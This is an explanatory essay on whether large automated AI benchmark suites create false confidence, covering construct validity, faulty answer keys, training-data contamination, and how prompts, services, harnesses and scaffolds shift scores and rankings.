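# Do large automated benchmark suites create false confidence in what AI models can do?

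## Benchmark suites and the charge that they mislead

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a metric, that researchers use to compare AI models. Each question or task, with its scoring rule, is called an item. A benchmark suite is a collection of benchmarks run and reported together, with software doing nearly all of the running and scoring. AI companies quote the scores when they release a model, and regulators have begun to use them too. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) points out that the European Union's AI Act relies on benchmarks to classify the general-purpose models that pose systemic risks.

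All these people want to know about a model's capability, meaning what it can do across a stated range of tasks and conditions, including tasks nobody has tested. Some researchers argue that the large number of automatic scores makes people surer about capability than they should be.

### From one question to a dashboard

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced a test of academic and professional knowledge that became known as MMLU. In one mathematics item, which uses invented units, 4 daps equal 7 yaps and 5 yaps equal 3 baps, and the test-taker must work out how many daps equal 42 baps. The correct answer, out of four options, is C, 40.

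A program called the harness prepares the item for the model. It adds a heading that identifies the subject as high school mathematics and the format as multiple choice, includes up to five solved examples, and ends the text with "Answer:". The model then assigns a probability to each of the letters A, B, C and D coming next. The harness takes the most probable letter as the model's answer and checks it against the key. GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time, answered this item correctly.

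The result for each item is then averaged with the rest. MMLU has 14,079 test questions in 57 subjects, so one more right answer raises the score by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. The largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9%, compared with the 25% expected from blind guessing. A dashboard is a page that shows many models' scores on a suite. The 43.9 would appear in GPT-3's row, under MMLU. A dashboard that ranks the models is called a leaderboard.

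Some publishers combine each model's scores on many benchmarks into a single number, called an index. Epoch AI, a research organisation, builds its Capabilities Index from 41 benchmarks. These include MMLU, for which the scores come from the developers' own reports. Epoch AI rescales multiple-choice results like these so that guessing counts as zero, which would turn a score of 43.9% into about 25%. Epoch AI calls an index value on its own "an abstract number" and publishes curves that translate it into expected scores on particular tests.

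Items have become harder to mark since 2020. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, describes version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index, which combines nine evaluations. One of them, HLE-Diamond, consists of 1,000 difficult questions with open answers. Because these can't be marked by matching a letter to a key, a second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, judges whether each answer agrees with the reference. HLE-Diamond carries 10% of the index, so one verdict from this judge moves the index by a hundredth of a point. Another evaluation, AA-Briefcase, has 91 office tasks with thousands of source files, and the model may take up to 500 turns on each task. Scores that look alike in a results table can also rest on different amounts of testing. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and draws an error bar around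 the mean, while Artificial Analysis runs HLE-Diamond once.

### How suites grew

The older suites have been superseded, but they show why researchers wanted so many tests. In 2018 most language systems could do only one task and did poorly on text from other sources. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) therefore combined nine existing English tasks, kept some of the answers private, and ranked systems on a website by their average score. Within a year the best systems beat the human reference score. Systems beat the human score on SuperGLUE, a harder successor, in about the same time. Hendrycks and colleagues inferred that if models match people on these tests but remain well below them at language as a whole, the tests must leave something out. They responded by testing more broadly, which is why their suite covers 57 subjects.

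BIG-bench, a still larger collection, followed in 2022. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) introduced HELM, which ran 30 models on 42 test scenarios. Liang and colleagues first listed the uses and qualities of a model that would be worth measuring, then stated which of them they had left out. For the 16 core scenarios, they measured accuracy and six other qualities, including robustness, fairness and toxicity.

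The Open LLM Leaderboard applied the same standardising idea to freely downloadable models. According to Latent Space's *Benchmarks 201*, it opened in summer 2023 and used a public harness from EleutherAI, a research group, so that others could reproduce the results. Hugging Face, the company that ran it, says more than 11,000 models were evaluated. As models neared human scores, Hugging Face replaced the tests with harder ones, and *Challenging Human-Level Models* reported that the ranking then looked very different. In March 2025, burtenshaw wrote on the company's site that the leaderboard was "completed, retired, dead".

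Today's indices avoid that end by changing their contents. Version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis index dropped three benchmarks that, as VentureBeat noted, AI companies had long cited in their marketing. In September 2026, version 4.3 raised the weight of tests with private tasks or answers from 40% to 45%, and version 5 has since replaced it. A reader who compares this month's value with one from the spring may well be comparing results from two different sets of tests.

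### What false confidence is

Calibration is how closely someone's confidence matches how often they are right. Hendrycks and colleagues measured it in GPT-3 and found that the model's average confidence in a subject could differ from its accuracy by as much as 24 percentage points. Researchers can also measure calibration in people who read benchmark dashboards.

Suppose a reader studies a dashboard and writes down 20 claims about a model, such as that it can summarise a contract, that it can find the bug in a short program, or that it will fail at three-digit multiplication without tools. The reader is 90% sure of each claim. About 18 would be true if the reader were well calibrated, but only 13 (65%) are, so the reader's confidence exceeds their accuracy by 25 percentage points. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because if each claim independently had a 90% chance of being true, 13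 or fewer would be true only about once in 400 attempts.

False confidence in this sense differs from overestimating the model. Some of the seven wrong claims may have been overestimates and others underestimates. Suppose a manager reads a mediocre score and becomes 95% sure that a model can handle at most a third of the office's routine letters, when it can handle two thirds. The manager is falsely confident but has underestimated the model. Someone who guesses too high but says that the guess could easily be wrong has overestimated the model without false confidence. Suites can produce errors like the manager's. Liang and colleagues gave every model simple, generic prompts for fairness, and they warned that a model that did poorly in their tests might do well in other conditions.

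### Ranking, level and prediction

Suppose model A scores 84 on a dashboard and model B scores 79. One reader might conclude that A is the better model, another that A has reached some level of ability, perhaps that of a trained professional, and a third that A will do well at processing insurance claims, which none of the benchmarks include. Evidence that is enough to support the first conclusion is not enough to support the other two.

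To rank one model above another, an evaluator needs to test both on the same items under the same conditions and find a gap larger than repeated runs would produce by chance. Benchmarks have a good record of ranking models. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt recounts that image-recognition models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, as on the much bigger ImageNet. Researchers also built a dataset to be as unlike ImageNet as possible, trained the main model designs on it from scratch, and got the same order. The scores did not carry over, even between similar datasets. Hardt doubts that rankings of language models on suites of many tasks are as stable, because adding a few weak models to the comparison can change the order at the top.

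A claim about level also needs a reference point on the scale and a reason to think that the score is evidence of the ability in question (its construct validity). MMLU's reference point is an estimate of expert performance, which Hendrycks and colleagues put at 89.8%. For medicine, they used the 95th percentile of real candidates on the US licensing examination, which is around 87%. Where they lacked such figures, they made what they called "an educated guess". A model that scores 90% on MMLU has therefore exceeded a partly guessed estimate of how well experts would answer examination questions.

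Predicting success on an untested task also requires an argument that connects the tested tasks with the new one. Publishers seldom offer this argument, and some caution against assuming that their results carry over. Wang and colleagues did not expect results on GLUE's diagnostic set to reflect performance in applications, and Artificial Analysis cautions that its index may not apply directly to every use. The reader with the insurance claims therefore has to supply the argument, but usually doesn't notice that it is missing.

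### The argument against large suites

The charge can take the form of an argument with four premises:

1. The scores in a suite share flaws.
2. The benchmarks overlap, so that many of them measure much the same thing.
3. Readers treat the number of benchmarks as a number of independent supports for what they believe.
4. When somebody checks the resulting beliefs against what models do outside the tests, the beliefs fail more often than the readers' certainty allowed.

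If all four hold, large suites produce false confidence. Independence between tests makes a large difference. If 21 tests each have a 70% chance of picking out the better of two models, the majority verdict is right about 97% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 70% of the time, the same as a single test, when all 21 go wrong together for a common reason. The dashboard can look the same in both cases.

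Critics have documented many flaws in benchmarks. Eriksson and colleagues reviewed about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024, more than half of them from 2023 or later. They started from one well-known critical paper and repeatedly followed references and citations to find others. They sorted the complaints into nine groups, which range from undocumented data and weak construct validity to commercial pressure, gaming and tests that become too easy for newer models. In one example, a model appeared to detect collapsed lungs in X-ray images with high accuracy. It had learned to detect the chest drain that doctors insert to treat the condition, and its performance fell by more than 20% once researchers removed the images with drains. However, the reviewers looked for papers that mainly criticised benchmarks and by default excluded those that present or use them. The review therefore shows what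 can go wrong but provides little evidence for the first premise about how often it does, or whether the benchmarks in one suite go wrong together.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) describes a flaw that many benchmarks may share. Exams work on people because people misunderstand concepts in familiar ways that good questions catch. A language model might misunderstand a concept in a way no person would and still pass. The paper reports such cases across models, tasks and domains. If the findings are right, the problem affects every benchmark that borrows its questions from human exams, and adding another exam would not fix it.

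The review by Eriksson and colleagues cites a 2024 finding by Ren and others that scores on many widely used safety benchmarks rise and fall with general capability, so a suite's "safety" column may largely repeat what its other columns measure.

The third premise is about people, and the evidence for it is weaker. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the same thing as capabilities. This habit is careless, but it doesn't show that anyone becomes more confident on seeing thirty benchmarks instead of three, which only an experiment with readers could show.

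On whether beliefs about models fail when checked, *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) describes an "illusion of competence". It compares models' results on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, with their results on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer, and finds that the model that does better on the puzzles is not always the more popular one. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because votes don't measure success at a task, and two tests with different aims can disagree without either being misleading. A proper check would ask readers to record their predictions and how certain they are in advance, then compare the predictions with results.

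### The case for suites

Defenders of benchmark suites can accept most of the complaints and still argue that the alternatives are worse. One alternative is anecdote, in which somebody puts a few science questions to a model and forms an impression that nobody else can reproduce. The other is marketing, in which the developer picks the tests and the conditions. Before HELM, models had results on an average of only 17.9% of its core scenarios, and some prominent models had no scenario in common. Liang and colleagues raised the average to 96.0%, using the same prompting method for all 30 models. They spent $38,001 on fees for commercial models and used about 19,500 GPU hours to run the open ones. They also released every prompt and answer so that sceptics could check them.

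A broad suite can also make readers less confident in a model. GPT-3 scored 69% on US foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry, barely above guessing. In HELM, a model from Microsoft and NVIDIA answered 72.6% of questions correctly on NarrativeQA, a reading test, but 38.9% after the evaluators introduced changes such as typing errors. Anyone who saw only the higher score in either pair would have had a less accurate picture of the model, and it took a suite to provide the lower one.

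The defence here is that people with suites know more than people without them. Artificial Analysis makes a similar comparative claim when it calls its index more useful for comparing models than any other metric in existence. The critics object to the gap between certainty and accuracy, so both sides can be right. For example, the reader with the 20 claims might have been 60% sure of each and right on 11 before opening the dashboard, then 90% sure and right on 13 afterwards. Accuracy would have risen by 10 points and certainty by 30, widening the gap from 5 points to 25. The two extra right answers help someone who only has to choose between two models, but someone deciding whether to let a model work unsupervised has more reason to worry about the gap.

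## What one benchmark score can support

Suppose a model scores 82% on a benchmark of mathematical word problems and its developer announces that the model can reason. The score is the percentage of answers that matched a key, but people also use reasoning to weigh evidence, plan a journey or spot the flaw in a contract. To use the score as evidence of reasoning, somebody has to define the ability, choose tasks that represent it, write items, set the answer key, choose a metric and interpret the result. A mistake at any of these steps can make the score poor evidence that the model can reason, even if the matching answers were counted correctly.

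*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a "phenomenon", the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. In GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school math word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is the share of answers that exactly match the key. A score's construct validity, meaning its value as evidence for a claim, depends on the claim as well as the test. For example, a GSM8K score of 82% can be good evidence that a model solves grade-school word problems but poor evidence that it reasons well in general.

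Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly, so their checks are indirect. An evaluator applying these checks to the word problems would ask whether the items cover all the important parts of mathematical reasoning (content validity), whether they resemble the settings in which people need it (ecological validity), and whether the scores predict later performance (predictive validity). The scores should also correlate with scores on other tests of mathematical reasoning (convergent validity) and much less with scores on a spelling test (discriminant validity). If the benchmark scores correlated as closely with a pure reading test as with a pure mathematics test, the benchmark might mainly be measuring reading ability.

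### From an ability to a number

One team may define "reasoning" as drawing valid conclusions from given premises, and another as solving unfamiliar kinds of problems. A model could pass the first team's test and fail the second's even if neither team made an error. Scores are also harder to interpret when an ability has several parts. GSM8K's creators attribute the difficulty of their problems to a combination of reading comprehension and logical reasoning, so a model that gets 18% of the items wrong may have misread them, reasoned badly, or both.

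The tasks in a benchmark are a sample of all the tasks that need the ability being tested. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The exam's writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score would not predict how well a model works with larger numbers.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI released in 2024, shows how hard it is to choose a good sample. The model receives the code of a real open-source project and a bug report, and has to fix the bug. The harness then runs software tests on the result. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, found that an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of the problems in under an hour, and that nearly half of them come from one project, the web framework Django. This is partly because human reviewers,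 trying to make the test fair, threw out more than two-thirds of the problems they read and kept those with clear descriptions and suitable tests. Working engineers often get vaguer requests, so this selection also made the problems less like the job.

A test item can require skills unrelated to the ability it is meant to measure. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), a press release about work by Bean and colleagues, describes a logic puzzle that the model must answer in a complicated format. A model that solves the puzzle but gets the format wrong looks worse at logic than it is. The metric can also make a model look better than it is by counting lucky guesses. On a test with four options per item, a model that knows 76% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 82%.

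The person who interprets a benchmark score is often not the person who built the test. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, imagines an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganises a team on the assumption that the model can take a turn at sorting incoming bug reports. Brand and Denain thought, more narrowly, that scores near the maximum would be strong evidence that models can fix small to medium issues in Python projects on their own. Sorting reports, designing new features and working on a company's private code are different tasks, and the director would need separate evidence for each.

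### What 445 benchmark papers report

Bean and colleagues examined how often researchers deal with these problems. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published up to 2024. A keyword search of titles and abstracts reduced these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, screened out all but 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read those and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark and reported how language models did on it. For each paper, a reviewer recorded how the authors defined the phenomenon they were measuring, where they got the items and how they selected them, which metric they used, whether they compared models statistically, and what evidence they gave that the benchmark was valid.

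About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. Only about 41% of all the papers therefore had a widely agreed definition. The Oxford Internet Institute's press release summarized this by saying that around half of the benchmarks aimed at abstract ideas "without clearly defining what those terms mean". That wording conflates lacking a clear definition with having a contested one, because a paper can state exactly what it means by "harmlessness" while other researchers disagree with its definition.

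Researchers often chose items for convenience. In 12.3% of the papers, they took all their items from easily accessible datasets, and in another 27.0% they took some from such datasets. Only 7.0% relied entirely on random selection from a defined range of tasks, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Convenient items may be representative, but the researchers gave readers no reason to expect it.

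Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. On a benchmark of 100 items, a model that scores 82% could plausibly have a true success rate from about 74% to 89%, so a model that scores 78% may be just as good. This range assumes that the items are a random sample of the tasks the reader cares about. If they were chosen for convenience, the range accounts for chance variation but not for bias in how they were selected.

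Just over half of the papers (53.4%) presented some evidence of validity. The reviewers set a low standard for this evidence, counting even a suggestion that the design better captured what users want.

These percentages describe what researchers reported, and a benchmark can be better than its paper. A 40-point gap on a thousand items is convincing without a statistical test. The coding also involved considerable judgement. Two reviewers coded each of 46 papers, and their average agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that would mean giving the same answer about 76% of the time.

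The review also gives every paper equal weight, however few people use its benchmark, and it leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. It can't be used to work out what share of the tests on a particular dashboard have these faults. It does provide some evidence for the first premise of the case against suites, that the scores in a suite share flaws. When 84% of papers omit the same kind of check, the benchmarks in a large suite will probably have many omissions in common. The review did not measure whether the resulting errors all push scores in the same direction.

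### When the answer key is wrong

Suppose a benchmark has 500 items and its answer key is wrong for 50 of them. A model that answers every item correctly will be marked wrong on those 50 and score 90%. Greater ability cannot raise a model's score above that.

Suppose another model scores 94%, which is 470 matches with the key. At most 450 of those can come from items with correct keys, so the model gave the same wrong answer as the key on at least 20 items. It may have seen the key during training (contamination), or it may have learned the same misconceptions as the people who wrote the items. The auditors may also have marked some correct keys as wrong. Luck is a poor explanation, because if each item had four options, blind guessing on the 50 bad items would match the wrong key only about 12 times on average. A score above the ceiling is therefore a reason to examine the model's answers,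 and ranking by score would wrongly place this model above the perfect one.

When models score below a benchmark's ceiling, random errors in the answer key distort estimates of their ability more than their rankings. If 10% of the key is wrong and models' wrong answers almost never match those errors, models that can solve 90% and 80% of the items will score about 81% and 72%. Both scores understate the models' ability, and the gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 9, but the ranking stays the same.

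A fault can also raise scores. If the harness accepted any answer on those 50 items, the model that can solve 80% would score 82%, and a model that can solve none of the items would score 10%.

In programming benchmarks, software tests serve as the answer key. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. OpenAI picked problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 cases, the tests required details of the solution that were not in the problem description. In one problem, for instance, the model must make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called get_annotation, so a working solution that gives the function any other name fails.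 In another 26 cases, the tests checked for features that were not in the description.

The 59.4% is a share of the problems that a strong model had trouble with, which are more likely than others to be faulty. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark. The true share could be higher, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 problems. Tests that accept bad solutions would mostly be among those 362, since models tend to pass them. Because OpenAI started from failures, it was bound to find mainly faults that lower scores.

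Eight months earlier, Brand and Denain had made a much lower estimate, that between 5% and 10% of the whole set was faulty. To reach it, they read 40 of the 85 problems that none of the five leading entries had solved and judged 14 of those 40 invalid. The two audits covered different problems and used different reviewers, and deciding whether a requirement is unfair or merely unstated takes judgement. Epoch AI's current page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, labels the benchmark "Flawed" and still quotes Brand and Denain's estimate.

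A perfect model would score 83.6% if all 82 problems were impossible. In the six months before the audit, the best published score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. A reader could easily have mistaken this for a slowdown in AI progress, when it was partly because models were running out of problems they could pass. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which are worth 6.2 points on this test. One problem's tests required a parameter that its description did not call for, and the model recalled the parameter from a later version of the software in its written reasoning. OpenAI concluded that the model had learned about some of the problems in training.

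OpenAI then recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, and audited that too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and 200 were found to be broken (27.4% of the whole set). Software engineers, working five to a task, found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI puts the share of broken tasks at about 30% and has withdrawn its recommendation. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its index of coding agents.

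This time the auditors also found faults that raise scores. In 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers said the main problem was tests that check too little. About another 25% had other faults, mostly ones that make correct solutions fail. If those tasks were all impossible, the highest possible score would be about 75%, but the best models had reached 80.3%. So they must have passed some tasks that the engineers considered broken, either by guessing the unstated requirement or by already knowing it. Outsiders can't work out which, because OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks, as Ganhotra points out.

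Expert authors make mistakes as well. FrontierMath consists of very hard problems that mathematicians wrote and checked for Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI warned in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* puts the final figure at 42%, and the list of changes shows that of 350 problems, 135 were corrected and 12 removed.

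| Benchmark | Items | Items reviewed closely | Judged faulty | Share of the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 138 that o3 often failed | 82 | at least 16% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (public tasks) | 731 | 286 that a filter flagged | 200 or 249 | 27% or 34% |
| FrontierMath | 350 | the full set, with AI assistance | 147 | 42% |

Of the three benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified has the lowest known share of faults when they are counted against the whole benchmark, although its auditors also checked the smallest portion of the set. The headline figures of 59%, 30% and 42% alone would make it look like the worst.

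As the worked example predicts, correcting FrontierMath raised scores across the board but left the rankings broadly the same, according to *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a post on Digital Applied's commercial blog. Someone who used the old scores to choose the best model for mathematics would probably have chosen well, but would have underestimated how much research-level mathematics the models could do. They might also have been quite sure of that estimate, given who wrote the problems.

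### Failing a different version of the test

Critics often test a score by giving the model altered or new questions. If it does well on the original questions but badly on these, they conclude that the original score was meaningless. Bean and colleagues mention one such result for GSM8K, where models did significantly worse on newly written questions of the same kind, probably because the old ones had leaked into their training data.

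The larger the drop on new items, the less the original score shows about the model's ability. Suppose a model scores 92% on the old items and 80% on new ones of equal difficulty. Twelve points of the old score were tied to those particular items, but the model can still solve four in five new problems. The original score would be no evidence of the ability only if the model's score on new items fell to that of a model without the ability. This comparison requires the new items to be as hard as the old ones. Replacing a 7 in a word problem with 7,316, for example, makes it a test of long multiplication as well, which could lower the score even if the model understands the problem.

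The argument is harder to make when the new task is of a different kind. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) invented small languages and described their rules to models in ordinary English, with no examples of correct output. They tested GPT-4o, Llama, OLMo and Qwen, running Qwen both with and without a "thinking" mode in which it first works through the problem in writing. Each set-up attempted each task 50 times. In one translation task, the ending -qw marks the past tense in one language and the future in the other, and the model has to keep track of about 15 such rules at once. In a harder one, the answer is mostly digits and punctuation marks and shares no characters with the prompt.

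All five set-ups did better than random strings on the first translation task. On the harder one, Zimmerman and colleagues scored each answer's resemblance to the key from 0 (none) to 1 (very close). The median score was 0.65 for Qwen with thinking, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for OLMo and Llama. The researchers compare these results with the models' scores on established benchmarks, such as 87.6% for OLMo on GSM8K and 79.5% for Llama on MMLU. (The comparison is looser for GPT-4o because they quote the scores of an earlier model, GPT-4.) They conclude that at least some of the established benchmarks probably lack construct validity.

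Zimmerman and colleagues reject the objection that their new tasks measure something other than reasoning, on the grounds that many things people call reasoning require the kind of abstraction the tasks demand. They may be right about that, but a task that requires abstraction can also require other skills, and a model can fail for lack of those. Writing whole sentences in repurposed punctuation is an unusual demand, much like the complicated answer format in the logic puzzle. The researchers found that the tasks whose answers looked least like normal English were the hardest, and they acknowledge that a wrong answer can't show whether a model failed to grasp the rule or grasped it but couldn't produce the output. Qwen did far worse on the harder task with its thinking mode off, although it was the same model. The researchers also note that their answer keys may not list every acceptable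 translation, in which case some correct answers got low marks.

Zimmerman and colleagues designed the tasks to test whether language models can do more than reproduce familiar patterns of words. Their main conclusion is that the models can, based on successes that include some perfect translations by Qwen. The failures on the harder invented-language task are evidence against the broad claim that a model with a high GSM8K score can apply whatever set of rules someone describes to it. They give a developer no reason to withdraw the narrower claim that OLMo solves most grade-school word problems. Bean and colleagues, who went through GSM8K step by step, judged it generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school mathematics, and asked for more clarity where people extend it to "logical reasoning".

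## How the evaluator's setup changes a score

A benchmark with sound items and a correct answer key still produces no score until somebody runs it. The evaluator who runs it has to decide:

- how to word the prompt around each item
- the sampling temperature, which controls how much chance enters the model's choice of each next word
- the token budget, meaning how much text the model may read and write (a token is a word or part of one)
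- how many attempts the model gets, and whether the best or the average counts
- which tools and which scaffold the model works with, a scaffold being the software that lets it act as an agent
- which company's service runs the model
- how the harness finds the answer in the text the model writes
- which scoring rule turns the answers into a number

All of these can change the score while the model and the items stay the same.

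### Prompts, temperatures and services

Epoch AI's December 2025 essay on these decisions, *Why benchmarking is hard*, compares four public programs that run GPQA Diamond, the set of hard science questions. One prompts the model to think step by step before it answers, while another only specifies how to present the answer. The programs' default temperatures range from 0, where the model always takes the most probable next word, to 1.

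Epoch AI ran gpt-oss, a freely downloadable OpenAI model, on GPQA Diamond with different prompts and temperatures and got average scores between 74% and 80%. The benchmark has only 198 questions, so six points is about 12 questions. Epoch AI found that the differences were not statistically significant and that scores varied about as much when the setup stayed the same, although The Decoder reported the range as the effect of the configuration. Developers' reported scores on this benchmark also match independent runs. The wording of the prompt therefore probably matters little on a simple test with a recent model.

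The choice of service made a much larger difference. Many companies run the same downloadable models and sell access to them. Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond on one such model, GLM-4.6, through 15 services. Scores ranged from around 80% to below 40%, according to The Decoder's reading of Epoch AI's chart. Some services refused requests when traffic was heavy. Others returned empty answers or cut answers off before their advertised limits. With another model, gpt-oss, one service never received the setting that controls how much the model reasons, so it did equally well at all three levels.

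For this experiment, Epoch AI retried a failed request up to three times and then marked the answer wrong. For its own dashboard, it normally reruns the test until the errors are gone, so it would not have published the lowest scores, but an automated pipeline without that check could. Epoch AI also found that the services handled GLM-4.6, a new model, noticeably worse than an established one. Scores are therefore least dependable just after a release, when people most want them.

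### An audit of cybersecurity benchmarks

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, examined eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 23 tasks and 48,662 questions. They tested ten models: two commercial, four general models with downloadable weights, and four that specialise in cybersecurity. They reconstructed how each benchmark's creators had run it and, where they could, changed one setting at a time, which sometimes had a very large effect on scores.

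| What changed | Model | One choice | Another choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the answer's length | GPT-5.4 | 0.3% (5 tokens) | 81.4% (16 tokens) |
| Rule for matching the answer | Primus-Merged | 0.3% (whole answer must match) | 80.0% (start of answer must match) |
| Answers included in the percentage | Gemma-4 | 100% (readable answers only) | 0.2% (all answers) |
| Where the harness looks for the choice | Gemma-4 | 45.7% (written answer) | 86.6% (probabilities of the options) |

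The service that ran GPT-5.4 rejects token limits below 16, so every request with the 5-token limit returned an error message. The harness searched these messages for answer letters, and 0.3% of the messages matched the answer key by accident. In the task where Gemma-4 scored 100%, only two of its 1,000 answers were in a form the harness could read, and both were correct.

The sampling temperature also affected scores. The paper that introduced one benchmark specifies a temperature of 1, but its released program in effect uses 0. Switching between the two changed Primus-Merged's score by 40 points, and 274 of its 500 answers switched between right and wrong. Most of the change came from how well its answers fit the required format, which has little to do with the knowledge being tested.

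These are the most extreme cases, and several affected a single model. The choice of matching rule affected eight models, by a median of 1.3 points. A score of 0.3% on multiple-choice questions is easy to spot as a fault because guessing would do better. Gemma-4's 45.7% is more misleading because it looks like the score of a mediocre model. On the same benchmark, Qwen3.6 scored 85.9% when the harness read written answers and 59.2% when it used probabilities. Qwen3.6 therefore leads Gemma-4 by 40 points under the first method and trails it by 27 under the second.

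Berriche and colleagues then ran all the benchmarks with a common harness. It standardised the prompt template, chat format, sampling, length limit, stopping rule, answer extraction, scoring, treatment of unreadable answers and method of combining results. The questions and correct answers stayed the same. Of the ten models, all except GPT-5.4 moved at least three places on at least one benchmark. Gemma-4 rose three to seven places on each of the eight benchmarks.

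The correlation between the old and new rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was between 0.42 and 0.73 on six of the benchmarks. It was 0.03 on another and −0.47 on the smallest, which has 100 questions. All four specialist models fell on that smallest benchmark, so someone who used its original ranking to decide whether to buy one could have chosen badly.

The choice of questions doesn't explain these moves. When Berriche and colleagues repeatedly resampled the questions, every move of three places or more kept its direction at least 97.7% of the time. But they did not rerun the models to see how much the rankings vary by chance, and models with similar scores can easily change places. They present their harness as a diagnostic tool and acknowledge that some of its rules, such as giving no partial credit, have reasonable alternatives, so the new ranking isn't the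 true one either. They also found that the documentation alone was not enough to reproduce 44 of the 72 settings they checked, so a reader often can't tell which rules produced a score.

### How much the scaffold matters

On tests of agents, the evaluator also chooses the scaffold, which supplies tools for searching and editing files, adds instructions, and selects what to keep when the record of the work gets too long. Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-Bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, a coding product from the model's developer, Anthropic.

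Some of the published differences may be due to chance. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by 27 points on a customer-service test, but that was a difference of 4 tasks out of 15, each tried once. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, therefore compared changing the scaffold (often called a harness) with repeating a run unchanged. They ran seven models with three scaffolds, Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, on the 45 hardest usable problems in SWE-bench Verified. Repeating a run unchanged altered the outcome of a median of 13% of the problems. Changing the scaffold also altered 13%, and changing the model altered 26%.

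No scaffold was consistently the best. Four of the models also attempted 445 easier problems, and on those Liu and Han could rule out a gap of more than 5 points in eight of the twelve comparisons between two scaffolds. But they also found real differences. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points, probably because it stops when a response reaches the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard problems.

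These findings are compatible with the larger effects Epoch AI reports. Liu and Han tested finished products, while Epoch AI notes that scaffolds matter most for weaker models. A poor connection between the scaffold and the benchmark can also be mistaken for a scaffold effect. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one.

The choice of scaffold seldom matters when one model is far better than another, but it matters more when models are close. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimated the effect of each model and each scaffold across many benchmarks, and the range of effects was 5.2 times as wide for models as for scaffolds. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22 agent benchmarks and estimated how well their rankings would hold up under new conditions, on a scale from 0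 to 1. Rankings of specific combinations of model and scaffold scored between 0.935 and 0.994, while rankings of models regardless of scaffold scored between 0.148 and 0.841.

Testing on more tasks would not close this gap. Suppose the differences between models that persist across scaffolds have a variance of 2, and the differences specific to particular model-scaffold pairings have a variance of 1. With one scaffold, the reliability of the model ranking can't exceed 2/(2 + 1), or 0.67, even with unlimited tasks. Averaging over two scaffolds halves the second variance and raises the limit to 2/(2 + 0.5), or 0.80. In the real data, Hardy and colleagues estimate that infinitely many similar tasks would add at most 0.097 to the reliability.

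A larger token budget doesn't always raise the score. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% with a scaffold that used 256.9 million input tokens and 57.8% with one that used 3.9 million.

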